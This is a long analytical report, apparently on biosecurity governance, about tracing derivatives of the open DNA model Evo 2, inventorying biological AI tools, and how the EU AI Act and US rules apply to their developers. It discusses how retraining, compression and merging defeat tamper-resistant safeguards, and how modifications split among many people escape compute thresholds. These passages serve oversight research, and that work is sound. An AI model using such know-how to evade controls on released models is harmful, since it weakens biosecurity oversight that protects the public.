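By its 2026 update, Arc Institute had counted over 88,000 downloads of Evo 2 from GitHub and over 100,000 from Hugging Face. GitHub users had also made 380 forks, which are personal copies of the code that they can edit. Like download counts for other models, these figures don't show how many people use the model.

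Arc also runs a website, Evo Designer, where people can use the model without installing it. Arc could in principle watch for worrying requests there, as Anthropic does with Claude. But Arc can't see who runs or changes a downloaded copy, and anyone who makes a new version can keep it private.

Arc hears about much of the research done with Evo 2 because academics publish. Its update describes one team that used the model to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and another that tested it on farm animals. Other scientists had cited the original preprint more than 200 times. Arc would not learn this way about a company that keeps its results secret or a hobbyist who never writes a paper.

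Public derivatives are scarce by comparison. At one point, Arc Institute's Hugging Face page for the 7-billion-parameter version showed 1,426 downloads in the previous month but only two fine-tuned models, and its page for a 1-billion-parameter version showed 713 downloads and one fine-tuned model. Perhaps hardly anyone fine-tunes Evo 2, since it is big and many people only want to score mutations. But fine-tuning is common in the field, accounting for about a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database. Some adapted versions of Evo 2 may be stored privately, and others may be on Hugging Face without a link to Arc's page.

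Arc also can't control whether corrections reach users. The Georgakopoulos-Soares Lab, which compressed Evo 2, found what it describes as a silent error in the original software. When a user feeds in a long sequence in pieces, the program returns plausible numbers that have almost nothing to do with the right answer. The lab includes a fix in its own version, *TurboQuant-Bio*. Arc could adopt the fix too, but anyone still running the old code would keep getting wrong numbers until they heard about it.

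### The "base model" field

The easiest way to trace a derivative is to read what its uploader wrote. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can name the parent model in a "base model" field, or list several parents if they have merged models. Some software adds information to the card automatically. Hugging Face uses the field to link parent and child. If the uploader doesn't specify whether the child is a fine-tune, a compressed version or something else, the site infers it. The instructions don't say that uploaders must fill in the field.

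The uploader of the compressed Evo 2 did this properly. The page credits Arc for the model and describes the change, which lets the 40-billion-weight version run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The page is under a personal username, but it leads to the code of the laboratory run by Ilias Georgakopoulos-Soares, who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' biosecurity review. An overseer could find someone to contact within minutes. However, Hugging Face mislabels the model as a fine-tune and doesn't track its downloads.

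Another account's *Evo 2* page repeats Arc's description of the 7-billion-weight version but lists no parent model, so anyone looking for copies by following the links from Arc's page would miss it. The model is probably an unmodified copy, although only comparing the files could confirm that. It had 16 downloads in the month before the page was recorded.

The largest study of these links, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), collected information on all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face and used the declared links to draw family trees. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen of these were derived from it directly, and only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. Some other lines of descent on the site run to almost 40 generations.

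Information about a model gets lost as others build on it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is, on average, about twice as long as its derivative's, and that roughly 30% of derivatives have cards containing words such as "automatically generated". In about 15% of some 320,000 parent-derivative pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent, and the changes tended to be from restrictive to permissive. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms. A developer who forbids certain uses in a licence can't count on the licences of later derivatives to include the ban.

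Laufer and colleagues could draw only the links that uploaders had declared. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Many of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. The two studies also report different figures for documentation. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues put the share without one at over 60% in one passage and over 50% in another. The studies may define a card differently, since the shortest card in the larger study is 11 characters long.

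### A chain with one blank

Suppose a university laboratory fine-tunes Evo 2 on wheat genes and uploads the result as Wheat, naming Evo 2 as its base model. A pseudonymous user then fine-tunes Wheat to work on barley and uploads the result as Barley, but leaves the base-model field blank. A third person compresses Barley to run on a laptop and names Barley as the base model.

| Model | Actual parent | Parent named by the uploader | What a visitor sees |
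|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Evo 2 | Evo 2 | A fine-tune of Evo 2 |
| Barley | Wheat | None | An original model |
| Small Barley | Barley | Barley | A compressed version of Barley |

Arc's page leads only to Wheat, so Arc would find one of the three derivatives. An overseer who started from Small Barley could trace it to Barley but not to Evo 2, even though Small Barley's uploader documented it correctly. If Arc discovered a serious flaw and wrote to everyone listed as having adapted its model, it would not reach the developers of Barley or Small Barley.

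### Comparing weights

A blank field can often be filled in from the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative stays numerically close to its parent, whereas two models that separate teams trained from scratch don't match up at all. Horwitz and colleagues subtract each weight in one model from the corresponding weight in the other, square the differences and add them up:

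D = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)²

Suppose a toy model has three weights: 2, 5 and 1. Its distance is 0.02 from a fine-tuned version with the weights 2.1, 5 and 0.9, and 98 from an unrelated model with the weights 7, −3 and 4. Real models have billions of weights, but Horwitz and colleagues found that they could use a small sample of each model with almost no loss of accuracy.

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which came first. The method uses upload dates for that. In 99.73% of more than 400,000 declared relationships, the parent was on the site before the child. The method also uses some rules based on how people use the site. If the distance is zero, one model is an exact copy of the other. The method also treats compressed models as having no descendants, because 99.41% of those with declared parents have none.

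Horwitz and colleagues tried this on three families of text and image models, and it identified the right parent for 79%, 80% and 85% of them. The same group's earlier method, from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), had rebuilt the tree of a well-documented family of five image generators with only one wrong link, but it found the right parent for between 19% and 51% of models in the three larger families. Real collections are much messier than a company's own series of releases.

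An error rate of 15% to 21% is good enough for finding models to look at more closely, but not for accusing anyone. The rate may be higher in an overseer's use, because the researchers checked their answers mainly against links that uploaders had declared, and none of the three families was biological. The test therefore provides little evidence about models whose uploaders left the field blank. But many errors would hardly matter to an overseer. If the method attached Barley directly to Evo 2 and missed Wheat, Horwitz and colleagues would count that as a failure, but the overseer would still learn that Barley came from Evo 2.

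### What a family tree leaves out

Neither approach could be used if the barley enthusiast had kept Barley on a home computer, because there would be no field to read and no weights to compare. Models are also sometimes removed after release. Of 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on the site. The deletion of one popular image generator had broken 3,038 links, and the researchers had to put it back into the family tree by hand.

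Some models gain abilities from another model without copying its weights. One group used Evo 2 to train a much smaller model, Evo2HiC, which helps predict how DNA folds inside a cell and needs about 500 times less time and memory. In this process, called distillation, the small model learns from the large one but has its own weights. Horwitz and colleagues describe tracing such relationships as largely unexplored. A rebuilt model is even further removed from the original. Boltz-1 does much the same job as AlphaFold 3, but its developers trained it themselves, so comparing the weights would show no relationship.

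Even a perfect family tree would show only that Barley descends from Evo 2. It wouldn't show whether Barley's owner is a plant breeder in Kenya or a student in Ohio, what they wanted the model for, or what data they used. Horwitz and colleagues list recovering the training data behind a change as an unsolved problem. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let developers prove how they trained a model while keeping the details private, but these help only with developers who are willing to take part.

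### Weights that resist retraining

Arc would have less need to trace derivatives if nobody could retrain Evo 2 for a harmful purpose. Researchers are trying to make models that resist such retraining, mostly language models. Their training methods remove some hazardous knowledge and make it slow to relearn, while keeping the model easy to adapt for everything else. In theory, a developer could then publish the weights and keep some control over what others turn them into. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so they think these methods will at best make harmful retraining too much trouble for most people.

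So far, these defences have looked better in tests run by their inventors, who often report that a model withstood thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers attacked such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a step can include many examples, but the outside results were clearly less favourable. The defences that lasted longer also tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent in general.

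The testing is also patchy. Most studies test only fine-tuning, although compression and merging can also weaken safeguards, and people do both for ordinary reasons. Two recent toolkits test a range of modifications, but Casper and colleagues find that neither covers all the important ones. Teams also measure resistance in different ways, so it is hard to say whose method is best. In language models, leaving hazardous material out of the training data has generally held up better than trying to remove it afterwards, so Arc may have chosen the more durable option.

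Chan and colleagues mention weight-locking, which is meant to stop people from recovering hazardous abilities, among the safeguards that developers have tried. A lock on Evo 2 would have to let a laboratory train the model on wheat, or on viruses that kill bacteria, and still block dangerous work on human viruses. This would be difficult because all of that is DNA and some of the skills involved probably overlap. A lock that blocked too much would defeat Arc's reason for publishing the weights. This difficulty is part of the case for restricting the most hazardous datasets, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, since a developer can't decide what other people train a model on after releasing it.

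## The Global Risk Index and the Epoch AI database: two attempts to list biological models

Arc can look for descendants of Evo 2, but even a complete list of them wouldn't show who builds biological models in general. That requires a wider list of models and their makers, which two projects have tried to provide. The research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which rates a small selection of tools on their potential for misuse. Epoch AI compiled a database of 1,196 models and recorded who built each one and what precautions the developers took, but did not rate the danger.

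Toby Webster, Richard Moulange and four colleagues published the index in September 2025 as a summary of their results and methods, according to the reference list of *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions.

### From 1,131 tools to 57

Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, one of the four colleagues, explained the method at a seminar. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team first defined eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. One category covers software that plans, simulates or automates experiments, so "tool" is a wider term than "model".

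A literature search produced 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45. From these 1,131, the team shortlisted 367 that might be among the most capable of their kind, then picked 57 to assess in detail. They wanted a mix of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse, so the 57 are not simply the most advanced tools on the list.

The team judged how much each of the 57 tools could help with misuse and how mature and available it was, then combined these judgements into one score. Thirteen tools were rated red, meaning the team recommended action, and 15 were rated amber, meaning they deserved a closer look case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools help with tasks such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

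The team chose the 57 tools partly because they looked capable, so these proportions, including the 23% rated red, don't apply to the other 1,074.

### Whether the riskier tools are more open

Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) are fully open source. This is weak evidence that dangerous tools are especially likely to be open. With only 13 tools, reclassifying one would change the share by almost eight percentage points. Availability is also part of the score, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the high ratings to both dangerous capabilities and accessibility. If two tools can do the same things but only one is free to download, that one is presumably more likely to be red. The share of open tools in the red group is therefore partly a result of how the team defined the group.

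Another result avoids this problem. Chan and colleagues report that the index team found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. If developers had been holding back riskier tools, the more capable ones should have been harder to get, but they weren't noticeably so. A selection of 57 tools could still hide a modest relationship. Of the 57, 47 (82.5%) had at least one open-source component. Openness seems to be more a habit of the field than something developers decide for each tool.

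The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and Chan and colleagues note that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. They give the total as 1,107 tools, 24 fewer than Zakaria, perhaps because they used a different version of the count. Both say the tools came from 76 countries, while the 57 finalists came from 24 countries.

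### The Risk Index Observatory

RAND is building a successor to the Global Risk Index, the Risk Index Observatory, which would stay up to date. Zakaria presented it as a plan in January 2026, and RAND describes it as under development. Eventually, software would search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model would read their technical descriptions and pick out those that experts should review. RAND would publish summaries and charts on a public website, and share detailed assessments and early warnings about new abilities with governments it trusts.

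RAND also plans a calculator for developers. After building a model, a developer would enter its characteristics and how they intend to release it, and the calculator would estimate the risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate. The calculator won't affect developers who don't care about the risk, but a graduate student who has never met a biosecurity expert could use it before uploading a model. A pseudonymous developer could too, if RAND lets people use it without identifying themselves.

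Searching the web might let the Observatory find tools that nobody has described in a paper. But a language model that relies on technical descriptions has nothing to use if the uploader didn't write one.

### How Epoch AI built its database

Epoch AI published its database in April 2026. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, paid for it and for a smaller predecessor. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reports that the predecessor covered more than 360 models.

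Epoch AI adapted its database's categories from the index, and collaborators at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied the first version of its search terms. The two lists are therefore not independent, and if those terms miss some kind of model, both lists may lack it.

To find models released since September 2024, the team searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two indexes of academic papers, and ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server. They found about 34,000 candidate papers. They then used GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to label each paper "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on whether its title and abstract suggested that it described the training of a relevant model. They kept the maybes because, at this stage, they thought missing a relevant paper was worse than including an irrelevant one.

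The team needed the full texts for the second filter. Software failed to retrieve 643 papers. The team downloaded 478 of these by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy. A language model then went through the full texts and discarded more papers. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash extracted the name, purpose, training data, openness and safeguards of every model in the remaining papers, and quoted the papers to support its answers. The resulting list had 1,196 models.

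People checked only some of these entries. A researcher reviewed every field for the 72 models that the team designated as notable, for example because a paper had more than 100 citations or a code repository had more than 1,000 GitHub stars. The team also checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. That check catches safeguards that the software reported by mistake but not ones that it missed, so the count of safeguards may be slightly too low.

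### Safeguards and risk assessments

By this count, 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguard. Developers documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5% of the models and reported testing for dangerous abilities for 2.3%. Even these low figures overstate how common such precautions are among biological models, because the database also includes the leading general language models, such as GPT-5.2, and 95% of those have safeguards. These language models account for more than half of the models with safeguards and 60% of those with risk assessments.

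Among the other models, 1.4% have safeguards. This can't be the share of notable biological models, because there are only about 50 of those, and 1.4% of 50 is less than one model. The figure is easy to misread that way because Epoch AI gives it in a sentence about notable models. The published percentages fit the following numbers, assuming that all the leading language models count as notable.

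| Group | Models | With a documented safeguard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | 22 | 21 | 95% |
| Other notable models | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| All remaining models | 1,124 | 13 | 1.2% |
| Whole database | 1,196 | 38 | 3.2% |

About 17 of the 1,174 models other than leading language models have a documented safeguard, and about a dozen have a documented risk assessment. About two-thirds of the 17 rely on measures that the developers added after training, such as software that blocks certain outputs. For about a third, the developers left hazardous sequences out of the training data, as Arc did with Evo 2.

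Little has changed since the earlier dataset, in which Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards for fewer than 3% of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a figure of 3% of 375 tools, probably from the same data.

Nearly half of the models in the database are for protein engineering or the design of small molecules, mostly for drugs. Some of these, such as a model that predicts whether a pill will dissolve, don't need a biosecurity review, so the 97% figure doesn't show that 97% of developers have been careless. The percentage among models that deal with pathogens would be much more informative, but outsiders can't calculate it because Epoch AI withholds the data on individual models' safeguards.

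Papers also don't mention everything their authors did. Google DeepMind described its consultation about AlphaFold 3 in a separate document, which a language model reading only the *Nature* paper would not have seen. A university committee might discuss a model without the paper mentioning it. Conversely, the team didn't count a sentence such as "we believe the benefits outweigh the risks" as a risk assessment, because it states an opinion and doesn't describe anything the developers did.

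### Open weights and shared parents

According to Epoch AI, about 58% of the models come with open code for running them, 46% with their training data, 28% with training code and 23% with open weights. But the extraction software could record weights as open only where the paper explicitly said so. If a student writes "our code is on GitHub" and leaves the weights in the same folder, the database would list open code but not open weights. The true share of models with open weights is therefore probably higher than 23%, though it's hard to guess by how much.

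Whether the weights are open also matters less for many of these models, because someone with the code and data could train them again. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. Developers who reported their computing used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lower end takes a single graphics processor about a day. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits progress in the field more than a shortage of computing. One person may be able to train a small protein model in two days on a decent computer, whereas EleutherAI's volunteers needed corporate donors to train their language models.

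About one in five models (253 of the 1,196) are fine-tuned versions of another. Of these, 58 started from ESM-2, a family of protein language models, 15 from ProtBERT, and seven each from AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2, the next most common parents. Scientists normally name the model they started from, so papers can provide this information when upload pages omit it, as they often do. Because so many models derive from ESM-2, a warning about it could be relevant to dozens of research groups, all of which have published papers with contact details.

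### Who the builders are

Universities made the vast majority of the models in the database, followed by research institutes and then companies. Most of the models came from the United States and China, with smaller numbers from the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Epoch AI has data on the organisations involved in 865 of the models, and 249 of those came from international collaborations.

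Companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models, partly because about 22 of the 72 are general language models, and companies build the leading ones. It is less clear who leads among the other 50 or so.

This is evidence against the idea that pseudonymous outsiders run the field. Documented biological models typically come from research groups with a head, a funder and a university, whereas on Hugging Face as a whole, unaffiliated accounts receive more than a third of downloads of recent models. An overseer who wanted to warn these groups could usually find an email address on the first page of the paper. The rebuilding of AlphaFold 3 fits the same pattern.

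The 331 models without organisation data do little to change this. Epoch AI explains that it linked models to organisations through their papers and that this didn't always work, so the missing data is not a sign of pseudonymous developers. Someone could probably fill most of the gap by reading the papers.

A harder problem is that the database was almost bound to produce this result, because it finds model builders through papers. Academics need papers to get jobs and grants and hobbyists don't, so this method will find academics but hardly any hobbyists.

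### Models without a paper

Anthony Gitter, who works on biological AI at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told a workshop on how scientists share computational biology that many developers "don't care about publications and have completely sidestepped this entire process" (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). They post their models and results on a blog or website instead.

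Gitter was speaking from experience, not from a survey, and gave no number. He also didn't say that these developers hide their identities. Ligo Biosciences, for instance, announced its partial rebuild of AlphaFold 3 on a web forum, where its founders answered questions. A search for papers could easily miss such a model, but an overseer who knew about it would have no trouble finding someone to ask.

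Companies' private models are missing too. Epoch AI acknowledges having limited insight into what biotechnology and drug companies build for their own use, such as the version of OpenFold3 that five drug companies are training on their private structures. Some of these models may be better than anything in the database. Their builders are identifiable, though, and have commercial reasons to keep the files to themselves.

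Some smaller gaps have more ordinary causes. The 165 papers behind paywalls may describe relevant models, and the published search terms are all in English. A compressed copy of someone else's model wouldn't normally have its own paper.

The index gives a rough idea of how much a literature search can miss, because its team also used other methods. Experts and the targeted search contributed 241 of the 1,131 tools, or 21%. Some of these probably had papers that the literature search missed. But experts can suggest only tools they have heard of, so they would probably also have missed a stranger's upload with 30 downloads.

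Neither inventory shows how many biological models come from people who belong to no organisation and publish no paper. There may be very few, because somebody who understands proteins well enough to build a useful model usually has a job in the field and wants credit for the work. But this reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to cause harm, who has reason to avoid credit.

### Starting from uploads instead

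A better count would start with the models on hosting sites and then look for papers. But Hugging Face had 3.27 million public models in late November 2026, almost a hundred times the number of papers that Epoch AI's software had to screen, and many of these models have no useful description.

A simple random sample of Hugging Face models would waste a lot of effort. If 23% of the biological models in Epoch AI's database are open-weight, there are about 275 of them, and even if all were on Hugging Face, they would make up only about one in 12,000 of the models there. The true number of biological models on the site must be higher, since it includes older models, copies and fine-tunes, but a sample of 10,000 uploads might still contain only a handful. Researchers would do better to pick out likely candidates automatically from the files, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how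 many they had missed.

They would also have to decide what counts as a separate model. Hugging Face hosts Evo 2 in several sizes, along with a compressed version and what is probably an unlabelled copy. A list meant to show who builds models should count all of these as one. Comparing the weights would help to group them, but a person would have to settle the doubtful cases.

Someone would then have to find out what each model can do. The index team assessed only 57 tools in detail, all of which had descriptions. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, said researchers can't check such judgements directly, because they would have to make the proteins in a laboratory and see if they worked as weapons. When his company and Microsoft asked experts to review a sensitive report, opinions varied widely with each reviewer's tolerance for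 risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because reviewers kept asking for cuts until all were satisfied.

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, had less difficulty with reviewers. The company asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly readily. It also tests models on harmless tasks that require abilities similar to those needed for harmful ones. A standard set of such tasks would allow hundreds of uploads to be tested in roughly the same way, though experts would still have to interpret the results.

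An upload count would be most useful next to a count from papers. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same calculation works for two lists:

N ≈ (A × B) / C

Here A and B are the lengths of the lists, C is the number of models on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a search of papers finds 300 open protein models, a search of uploads finds 200, and 100 are on both lists. Half of the uploaded models have a paper, so the papers probably cover about half of all open protein models, and the total would be about 600. The two lists together contain 400 different models, which leaves about 200 that neither search found.

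This works only if models with papers are no more likely to appear among the uploads than models without. They probably are more likely, because scientists who publish a paper often upload the model too, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. No such calculation can include models that people never share. But the list of uploads without papers would be valuable in itself, since it should include the unaffiliated builders, if there are many.

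### What the two inventories keep secret

The index team did not publish the names of the 57 tools. Epoch AI names its models but withholds the information about their safeguards, which researchers and others with a legitimate interest can request by email. Both presumably did this because an attacker could use a list of fully open red tools to choose what to download, and a list of models without safeguards would be nearly as useful.

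This makes the index harder for outside researchers to use. At a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues tried to find out which laws and policies cover the tools in the index, starting with protein engineering, the category in which the index recommends action on the most tools. They didn't know which tools the index team had assessed, so they built a substitute list from Epoch AI's data (*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, 2026). They found 361 protein engineering models and assigned 103 of them to countries by the corresponding author's affiliation, including 42 to the United States and 11 to the United Kingdom. They can't tell how many of the tools the index assessed are on their list.

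Manlangit and colleagues could check Epoch AI's list because it names the models. They noticed that the influential protein models ESM-2 and ESM3 were filed under "general purpose" and so didn't appear in their count. ProteinMPNN, a popular design tool, was missing from the list, perhaps because it came out before September 2024. Nobody outside the index team can check the 57 finalists for similar errors. Manlangit's hackathon team also withheld the part of its own data that links tools to risks, so anyone checking its work will face the same problem it had with the index.

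Secrecy also makes the ratings harder to use. A hosting site that wanted to review the eight open red tools wouldn't know which ones they were. A university safety committee wouldn't know either, and because it isn't a government, it may not qualify for the Observatory's detailed assessments. It is unclear whether the developers of the 13 red tools know how the team rated them.

This protection is only partial. Many of the index's tools came from published papers, and a specialist could probably guess several of the red ones. Epoch AI has published its search terms and the instructions it gave to the language models, so someone with a modest budget could repeat the extraction and recover much of what it removed. The extra effort might deter casual troublemakers, but they are unlikely to get far with a protein-design tool anyway, and people with the skill to do real damage with one are the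 least likely to need the list.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience could share more without publishing names. They could let a few independent scientists check the ratings in confidence and, if they haven't already, write privately to the developers of the red tools. It is too late to recall the files of the eight red tools that are fully open, but their developers may well be working on the next version.

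## The EU AI Act and US frontier AI laws: whom they can hold responsible

RAND could write to the developer of every red tool, but the developers could ignore the letter. A regulator can require an answer only if a law applies to the developer. Legislators in Europe and the United States wrote their main AI laws with companies such as OpenAI in mind. These laws mostly assign duties based on the amount of computing used to train a model, and sometimes on the developer's revenue. Most biological models are too small or too specialised to be covered, whether they were built by a professor or by someone whose identity is unknown.

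### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly a model that can do many tasks and form part of many products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

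The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included several smaller models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, and that it later judged these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

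The Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less computing as having systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

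*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10²⁵ threshold or the power of designation. It also did not postpone the duties on these models, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The 10²³ threshold appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise without new legislation.

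### The exemption for open-source models

The provider of an open-source model doesn't have to write the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

The exemption's conditions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open". The provider has to publish the weights, the model's design and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A licence that allows only research or charges businesses doesn't qualify. The European Commission allows providers to verify users' identities for safety reasons, so a provider could limit access to verified users and keep the exemption. But if the provider collects personal data for anything other than security, the Commission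 treats that as payment, and the exemption no longer applies.

The exemption removes two of the duties most useful for finding out who built a model: documenting how the developer trained and tested it, and appointing a representative who can be contacted at a European address. Developers must still provide a summary of their training data, which is useful because so many uploaders currently disclose nothing about theirs.

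### Volunteers and pseudonymous uploaders

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can be "a natural or legal person", so an individual can be one, even if the model is free. The European Commission counts an upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, and it regards the uploader, not the hosting site, as the provider. If a group of people builds a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the group itself. EleutherAI had no legal entity in 2022, but under today's rules that would not have been a complete defence. The Commission might have treated Connor Leahy personally as the provider.

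EleutherAI's largest model of that time, GPT-NeoX-20B, would nevertheless have fallen just short of the line in the Commission's final guidelines, though it would have exceeded the one in the draft. It had 20 billion weights and was trained on about 470 billion tokens, the small units into which a model divides its data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total was roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP.

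An informal group could reach 10²³ FLOP today. One hundred high-end processors, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about a month. A wealthy individual could rent them.

The bigger obstacle is that the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines refer to the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of placing a product on the market. According to the handbook, occasional supplies by hobbyists are not normally commercial, but supplies by a non-profit may be, depending on how regular they are and what the supplier intends. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research. A hobbyist who uploads one model and earns nothing from it therefore probably has no duties as a provider, however capable the model is.

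The Act would in theory apply to a pseudonymous person who otherwise qualified as a provider. A provider must release the model under its "own name or trademark", and a pseudonym would presumably count, or anyone could avoid the Act by using one. But before the Commission could collect a fine, it would have to get the account records from the hosting site, and those might not identify the person.

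### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Most people who upload models have adapted somebody else's. The European Commission considers such a person the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Someone who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. A person who exceeds the threshold with a model that doesn't have systemic risk has to document only the changes.

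Suppose a pseudonymous user fine-tunes a protein model with 650 million weights on 100 million tokens, where a token is usually one amino acid.

6 × 650,000,000 × 100,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², some 85,000 times the compute in the example. If the user knows how the original model was trained, the threshold is instead a third of the compute used to train it. If that training used a trillion tokens, the user would have to train on more than a third of a trillion to exceed the threshold, since the number of weights is the same in both runs. That is about 3,300 times the 100 million tokens in the example. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold at present.

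The test measures the amount of training, not what the model learned from it. A short run on the right data can partly restore abilities that a developer such as Arc tried to keep out, using far less than a third of the original computing. Such a run could in principle still meet the European Commission's underlying criterion, which is a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk. But the Commission tells developers in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, so few will expect a smaller change to count.

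Small changes by different people aren't counted together either. If ten users in turn each added a tenth as much training as the original model received, the final model would have twice the original's training, but none of the ten would have crossed the threshold.

### Whether a protein or DNA model is general-purpose

The rule for modifiers matters only if the original is a general-purpose model, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest that a protein model isn't one. The Commission chose language as a criterion because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission sees no other kind of output that gives a model such a wide range of abilities. One of its examples of a model that doesn't qualify is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to model physical systems.

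Under the guidelines, a model that fails the usual criterion still counts as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Before the Commission published the guidelines, the Austrian regulator RTR had advised that general-purpose models are not limited to language models.

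The Act can be read as either including or excluding biological models. One of its recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret a law, treats models with at least a billion weights as general if they learned from a large amount of data. An annex lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output to consider when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. Legislators probably wouldn't have mentioned these sequences if they wanted to exclude biology altogether, but they may have been thinking of chatbots that can also read DNA rather than models built only for biology.

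In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) proposes two ways to treat biological models as general-purpose AI under the Act. The AI Office could announce that a protein sequence is a kind of language, or it could accept that a model which does many different things with proteins is general enough. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) doubt that the guidelines allow the first reading, because the Commission's reasons for choosing language, and its reference to speech, fit only human language. The second reading is more convincing. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and design new proteins, but a court could decide either that these are "distinct tasks" or that they are variations on one. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that, for now, the Act doesn't meaningfully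 regulate ESM3.

They chose ESM3 partly because anyone can download its smallest version. They say that version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's threshold, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version. The smallest has 1.4 billion weights, and a single pass through the 771 billion tokens they mention would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Hopkins gives 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version, which fits its 98 billion weights much better.

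EvolutionaryScale offers the large version only through its own servers, with safety filters. If the Commission dropped the language requirement and kept the 10²³ threshold, its rules would cover the version the company already controls but not the one on Hugging Face.

The EU AI Act would apply to Evo 2, a large model, if Arc's release counted as commercial. But because the model is open source, Arc would only have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of training data that it has already published. Arc would have to assess biological risks only if the Commission also designated Evo 2 as a systemic risk.

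### The United States

The 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report their training plans, their measures for protecting model weights and their safety test results. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but 10²³ for biological ones. The large versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold. However, the requirement applied to companies, so it is doubtful that it would have covered a university laboratory, let alone a community on a chat server.

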